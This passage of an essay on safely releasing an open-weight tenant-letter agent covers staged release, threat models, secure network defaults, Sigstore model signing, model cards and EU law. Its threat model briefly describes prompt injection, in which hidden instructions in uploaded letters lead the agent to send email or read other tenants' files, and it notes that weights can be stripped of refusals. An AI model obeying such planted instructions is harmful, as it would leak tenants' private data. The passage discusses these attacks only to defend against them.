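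| What the group monitors | All the agent's actions and errors | The agent's actions, with the advisers' consent; weekly interviews | The agent's actions, complaints, requests for the files | The hosted agent's actions, reported flaws, copies exposed on the internet |
| Who decides | Project leader | Project leader and the university's security officer | A panel with outside members | The same panel |
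| What the group can undo | Everything | Access to the agent, but not emails it has sent | Access to the agent and future downloads, but not existing copies | Access to the hosted agent only |

The gated stage is hard to reverse because any of the 40 researchers could leak the files. If each has a 0.1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak is about 4%. The group should therefore finish testing the weights and letters before this stage, as if it were about to publish them. Testing the weights means removing the model's refusals and measuring what it can do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss on a much larger budget. The group should also check whether a neighbour could recognise a tenant from the letters after the names are removed. If so, it may have to publish only a description of the letters.

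Passing a test is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the agent does something unauthorised in a fraction p of sessions, the formula used earlier for leaks gives a chance of (1 − p)^n that n independent sessions all go well. That chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n. After 1,000 sessions without an unauthorised email, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 300 such emails in 100,000 public sessions. The rate could be higher among the public, because housing advisers probably write clearer requests than most tenants and nobody in the test is trying to trick the agent. Similarly, if 20 beginners all install the agent safely, the true failure rate could still be about 14%. Where possible, the group should make an error impossible instead of relying on a test to show that it is rare. For example, the agent could draft the email and leave the tenant to send it.

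The developers shouldn't decide alone whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, argue that this decision combines technical and moral judgement, and that neither the safety team nor its managers should make the moral judgement alone. Here, a panel could include a tenants' organisation, a housing lawyer and someone from the university's data protection office, and the developers would present the evidence and answer the panel's questions.

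The group should also agree in advance when to go back a stage. It might decide to suspend the agent after a single email to the wrong person, and name someone who can do this at a weekend without calling a meeting. Gipiškis and colleagues describe safety engineering as a cycle that continues after release, because new risks may call for new measures or changes to the product.

### A threat model and protective settings

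The group's threat model can fit on one page:

- Strangers will scan the internet for copies of the agent. They must not be able to use one without logging in.
- Some letters will contain hidden instructions, and some of these will fool the model. It must not be able to send email or open another tenant's letters as a result.
- People who install the agent may know nothing about networks. The program must be safe if they never open the settings.
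- Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards. The group can't prevent this, so it has to decide whether the model is safe to publish without them.

Other developers can learn from the last point what not to rely on. With many existing tools, operators have to discover this kind of limit themselves. *InferD* (2026), a paper on decoy AI servers, cites a scan of 320,102 publicly reachable language-model services that found missing logins were widespread.

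The downloadable agent should listen only on localhost. If the operator wants other machines to connect, the program should not start without a login. The container instructions need the same restriction, which Ollama's lacked. Listening on localhost doesn't stop the DNS rebinding attack that reached Ray through a developer's browser, so the agent should also check the site name in the browser's request. Jupyter Notebook, a tool for running code in a browser, gained this check in version 5.6.0, according to Project Jupyter's *Changelog*, although the developers initially left it off while they dealt with problems on Macs.

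The agent should be able to read the letter a tenant uploads and nothing else on the computer. It should run in a sandbox from the start and have its own mailbox, so that a manipulated model can't search the tenant's private email. The group should publish the weights as safetensors and the letters as plain text, with no custom code that runs during loading.

The release also needs a way to deliver fixes. In *No Keys to the Kingdom Required*, Karl, Musch and colleagues (2022) found 4,221 internet servers that let strangers in without a login and checked them every three hours for four weeks. Only 101 (2.4%) changed to a different version of the software, and more than half were still open at the end. Most of the others had gone offline or behind a firewall. A notice on a website would therefore reach few of the people who need it. The agent should update itself, or at least show a message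 when it starts, and accept only updates that the group has signed.

Researchers who find a flaw need a private address for reporting it. In July 2021 someone emailed the Jupyter developers to ask how to report a security problem, and sent the report five days later. The developers released a fix 16 days after the report and published the details four days after the fix, according to Project Jupyter's *CVE-2021–32797 and CVE-2021–32798 Remote Code execution in JupyterLab and Jupyter Notebook* (2021). They described handling security flaws as "far from easy". At a university, at least two permanent employees should receive messages sent to the reporting address, because the student who wrote the code will eventually graduate.

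### Jupyter's change of default

Jupyter also provides some evidence on whether a secure default works better than a warning. Versions before 4.3 had no login by default, which let anyone who could reach the server run code on it. Version 4.3, released in December 2016 (Project Jupyter, *Security release*, 2016), required a token. Most users hardly noticed, since the program creates the token and passes it to the browser window it opens, so they normally have nothing to type (Project Jupyter, *Jupyter notebook changelog*).

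The number of open servers didn't fall immediately. The security company DataGravity found 481 in December 2016 and 632 on 24 January 2017, according to Help Net Security's *Jupyter Notebook unwittingly opens huge server security hole*. This isn't surprising, since a new default doesn't protect people who keep the old version.

The best later evidence comes from a scan of the internet by Karl and colleagues in June 2021. The table shows some of the programs they looked for. The first four are notebook programs, and the others manage groups of servers.

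| Program | Login required by default | Warning | Servers found | Open servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupyter Notebook | Since version 4.3 | Not needed | 9,549 | 313 (3.3%) |
| JupyterLab | Yes | Not needed | 1,369 | 53 (3.9%) |
| Zeppelin | No | None | 1,033 | 82 (7.9%) |
| Polynote | No | On the download page | 8 | 8 (100%) |
| Hadoop | No | None | 923 | 556 (60.2%) |
| Nomad | No | Prominent | 1,231 | 729 (59.2%) |

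Nomad's documentation warned that the program was not secure by default and Hadoop's did not, but almost the same share of each program's servers was open. This suggests that warnings do little, although Karl and colleagues call their evidence on warnings inconclusive. A warning may have persuaded many people never to put the program on the internet, and a scan would miss them. The programs also have different users, which could affect the comparison.

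The evidence for secure defaults is stronger, but the paper is inconsistent about how much Jupyter's change achieved. Karl and colleagues write in their discussion that very old versions made up less than 5% of Jupyter Notebook servers but 80% of the open ones. If so, at least half of the very old servers were open, compared with about 0.7% of the rest. But earlier they write that most open servers ran versions released slightly after the change. The owners of those servers must have switched the login off.

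Some users disabled Jupyter's authentication. Karl and colleagues found a popular answer on a programmers' forum, with over 80,000 views, that explained how to remove the password and called this "very unsafe". In *How Do You Disable Authentication*, Necromuralist (2016) complained that the token had broken the extension he used to open notebooks in his text editor, so he had temporarily gone back to an older copy of Jupyter. A developer who changes a default should first test the most popular add-ons and help their authors adapt, because people will otherwise disable the protection to keep working.

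Even so, Jupyter's new default seems to have worked reasonably well. Aqua Security's *Real-world Cyber Attacks Targeting Data Science Tools* describes a later, undated search that found only 70 open notebooks among about 10,000 visible ones. That search used a different method, so the drop from 313 may not be real. The remaining open servers were in real danger. Karl and colleagues set up a decoy notebook, and strangers attacked it 99 times in four weeks.

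A default that is safe on a laptop may be unsafe on a research centre's shared computers, where a notebook's traffic often crosses a network that other people use. *The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) describes the default way of starting a notebook there as the easiest and most popular, but also the least secure. The centre's solution was a service that sets up an encrypted connection with a token and gives the user one link to paste into a browser. The tenant group should check its defaults for each way of installing the agent, including on a university server.

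### Signing a model

A tenant who downloads the agent also needs to know that the files came from the university. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that it covers all the files in a release together, including the weights, settings and datasets. The developers recommend using it with Sigstore, a free signing service. The process works like this:

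1. The signing program calculates an exact fingerprint, called a hash, of each file.
2. It puts the hashes in a list called a manifest.
3. A member of the group logs in with a university account. Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a signing key and is valid for only a short time.
4. The program uses the key to sign the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file, so the model's own files don't change.
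5. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log.
6. The user, or the website that hosts the model, enters the identity it expects to find. The verification program recalculates the hashes and checks them against the signed manifest, then checks the certificate and the log.

The signature remains valid after the certificate expires because the log shows that the group signed before it expired. The log also makes it harder for a rogue employee to secretly sign a model in the organisation's name, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. Developers can instead sign with their own long-term keys. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the user then needs the developer's public key to check the signature.

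A successful check shows that the holder of a particular account signed these exact files, but not that the files are safe. A signed pickle file can still run harmful code, and a signed model can still give bad advice or have been trained on illegal images. An old version with a known flaw also keeps its valid signature.

As with the fake OpenAI repository, the user also has to know which account is the real one. IBM tells people who download its Granite models to check for a specific IBM email address. Attackers can also steal an account. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, the service accepts a valid login as proof of identity. The real owner can discover a false certificate later, but only if someone checks Sigstore's logs.

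Signatures are also less useful to beginners, because many of them run a compressed copy of a model that somebody else has converted for home computers. Conversion changes the files, so the original signature no longer matches. The tenant group could avoid this by publishing and signing a compressed version itself. The website that hosts the files could also verify the signature and show the result next to the download button, since few tenants will type a verification command.

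### Model cards and datasheets

A model card is a short document that describes a model's purpose, training, test results and limitations. Researchers at Google proposed the idea in 2019, and Hugging Face now displays a model's card on its page. A datasheet describes a dataset's purpose, collection method, contents, suitable uses and maintainer.

The tenant group's model card should name the original model and any other model used to write its training examples. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, point out that developers rarely disclose this, so people who build on a model can't tell where its behaviour came from. They also criticise vague warnings such as "may generate harmful content". It would be more useful to write that the model misread the deadline in 14 of 200 test letters, and to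 describe the ones it misread.

Several studies have measured how often developers complete model cards. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined models on Hugging Face in 2022. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) collected all the site's public repositories four years later. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) counted entries in AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of a model's components and properties.

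| Study | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 74,970, in October 2022 | 43% had a card; 17.4% of the cards covered limitations |
| Chae and colleagues | The 500 most downloaded, in January 2026 | 99.6% had a card; 75.2% had safety information; 21.2% had a policy on acceptable use |
| *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* | About 98,000 | 16.7% listed technical limitations; 9.8% had a safety risk assessment |
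| Mojica-Hanke and colleagues | About 3 million, in September 2026 | 66.4% had a card |

Cards have become more common, but this doesn't show they have become more informative. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues checked only whether a card file existed. Chae and colleagues searched for safety-related words, so a single sentence could count. The bill-of-materials study recorded no intended use for any model, so it probably misses some information. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. One of these, the card for an early Stable Diffusion model, has a section on intended use.

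Cards tend to have gaps in the sections that matter most to non-experts. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scored 100 model cards and found that more than 90% described the model's architecture and test results, while only about 60% listed uses the model was not meant for. Datasets seem to be worse documented. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite a study of 11,682 popular dataset cards in which 3.47% described the source of the data and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations. In July 2022, only 1,925 of the 6,758 datasets on Hugging Face had a non-empty card, according to *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023). By September 2026, 71.1% had a card, though some may have been empty.

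There is much less evidence on whether anyone reads model cards. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, one of the researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. In one batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29%, while similar models without new cards showed no significant change. In the other batch of 26, downloads rose by about 2%, as they did for models without new cards. The researchers suspect that the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect in that batch. But a better card might attract downloads just by making a model look more professional, and downloads don't show whether people used the model more safely.

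One participant interviewed for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) doubted that many people would read a whole card before starting work, since some look at documentation only when they get stuck. They also said that people without training in machine learning don't know what to look for. Another participant compared the cards to summaries of academic papers.

The group should therefore put its most important warnings in the agent, where a tenant can act on them. It could place this text above the draft reply: "This letter may be wrong about deadlines. Check the date with a housing adviser before you send it." Before release, the group could show this screen to a few tenants and ask what they would do next. If they would send the letter without checking the date, the group should change the screen.

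### European law and NIST guidance

Open publication does not exempt the group from European law. The EU's AI Act excludes models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The group can probably rely on this exclusion during its internal work, but not once tenants use the agent for help with real letters.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to provide technical documentation, information for other developers, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues explain that developers of free and open-source models must provide only the last two, unless the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model normally takes on these duties only if they use more than a third of the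 computing used to train the original. If the original model was trained on 2 trillion tokens and a group modified it using 60 million, the group used about 0.003% as much computing, so it is probably not responsible for the documents about the original model.

Separate duties apply to the agent even if it is open source. Since 2 August 2026, it has had to be clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system, and systems that generate text have had to mark it in a form software can recognise. Generative systems that were already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to add the marking. Duties for high-risk systems, such as data quality requirements, begin in 2027 and 2028.

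The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices supplied commercially. It generally doesn't cover open-source software that its developers don't make money from. If the university started selling the agent to letting agencies, it would have to follow the rules for manufacturers. Under the timetable in the 2024 law, manufacturers' duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting began on 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most of their other duties start on 11 December 2027. The law also sets lighter duties for "open-source software stewards", organisations that provide lasting support for open-source software intended for commercial use. They must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they don't face fines.

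The tenant group may want its licence to ban landlords from using the model to write threatening letters. But standard open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0, let people use a model for any purpose. Chae and colleagues argue that a separate use policy conflicts with such a licence and may be impossible to enforce. A custom licence could include the ban, but a developer who relies on the AI Act's exemption could lose it, because the exemption covers only licences that let people freely use, change and share a model. The tenant group probably doesn't need the exemption and could choose a custom licence, though people who want to misuse the model would ignore the licence.

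Few developers on Hugging Face mention the AI Act. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than 4.2 million cards, a million discussions and 73 million changes to repositories, and found just over 1,500 references to it. Most statements about compliance said who was responsible for it, not how developers had achieved it. Developers can comply with a law without mentioning it, so these counts don't show how many are breaking it.

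The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance. Its AI Risk Management Framework (2023) recommends assigning responsibility, identifying who a system could affect, measuring the risks and acting on the results. A 2024 companion document applies the framework to generative AI. Special Publication 800-218A (2024) adds practices for AI, including protecting a model's weights and checking the training data for tampering, to NIST's general advice on secure software. The tenant group could use these documents as checklists, but they don't set an acceptable number of wrong emails.

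### What to ask of unpaid maintainers

Most open-source developers have no release panel, security officer or lawyer. Many work unpaid in the evenings, and may reasonably say that they gave their work away and owe strangers nothing more. If the demands on them become too heavy, some will stop publishing, and beginners will be left with fewer tools or with copies that nobody maintains. Even offering a contact address can be a lot of work, as OpenClaw's maintainers found.

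The duties should therefore depend on how many people use an artefact and how much damage it could do:

- Someone who shares an experiment should use a safe file format, make any server listen only on localhost, and write on the first page whether anyone will fix security flaws.
- A group whose program strangers install should also require a login for connections from other machines, sign its releases, provide a security contact and deliver updates.
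- An organisation that makes money from an artefact, or publishes one that could do serious harm, should also release it in stages, pay for outside testing and let outsiders take part in the decision.

The first level takes little time. A notice that a project is unmaintained takes a minute to write. Even a detailed model card took Liang and colleagues an average of 40 minutes, although the tests that a good card reports can take weeks. A secure default takes longer to build, as Ray's developers found, but it saves every user from configuring the protection themselves.

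Platforms can take over some of the routine work. Liang and colleagues found that training software had automatically written about 85% of the environmental impact sections in the few cards that had one. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues want platforms to provide automated checks and templates for legal documents. Hosting sites can also build in Sigstore's signing tool to sign models during upload. Developers would still have to write about limitations themselves, because no template can supply details a tenant needs, such as which letters the model misreads.

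Companies that profit from free software should also share the cost of keeping it secure. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component to report it to the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written. A fix is more useful than a report alone, but someone still has to review and release it. Companies or governments can pay for that work. Anthropic has a fund for open-source security, and Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays people to maintain widely used open-source software.

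Research funders could also pay for the maintenance of smaller projects. The tenant group's grant might pay for a programmer one day a week for three years after the release. If nobody will pay for that, the group can still publish a paper and a datasheet, and offer the hosted agent until an announced closing date. It shouldn't encourage tenants to install a program that can read their letters if nobody will fix it.
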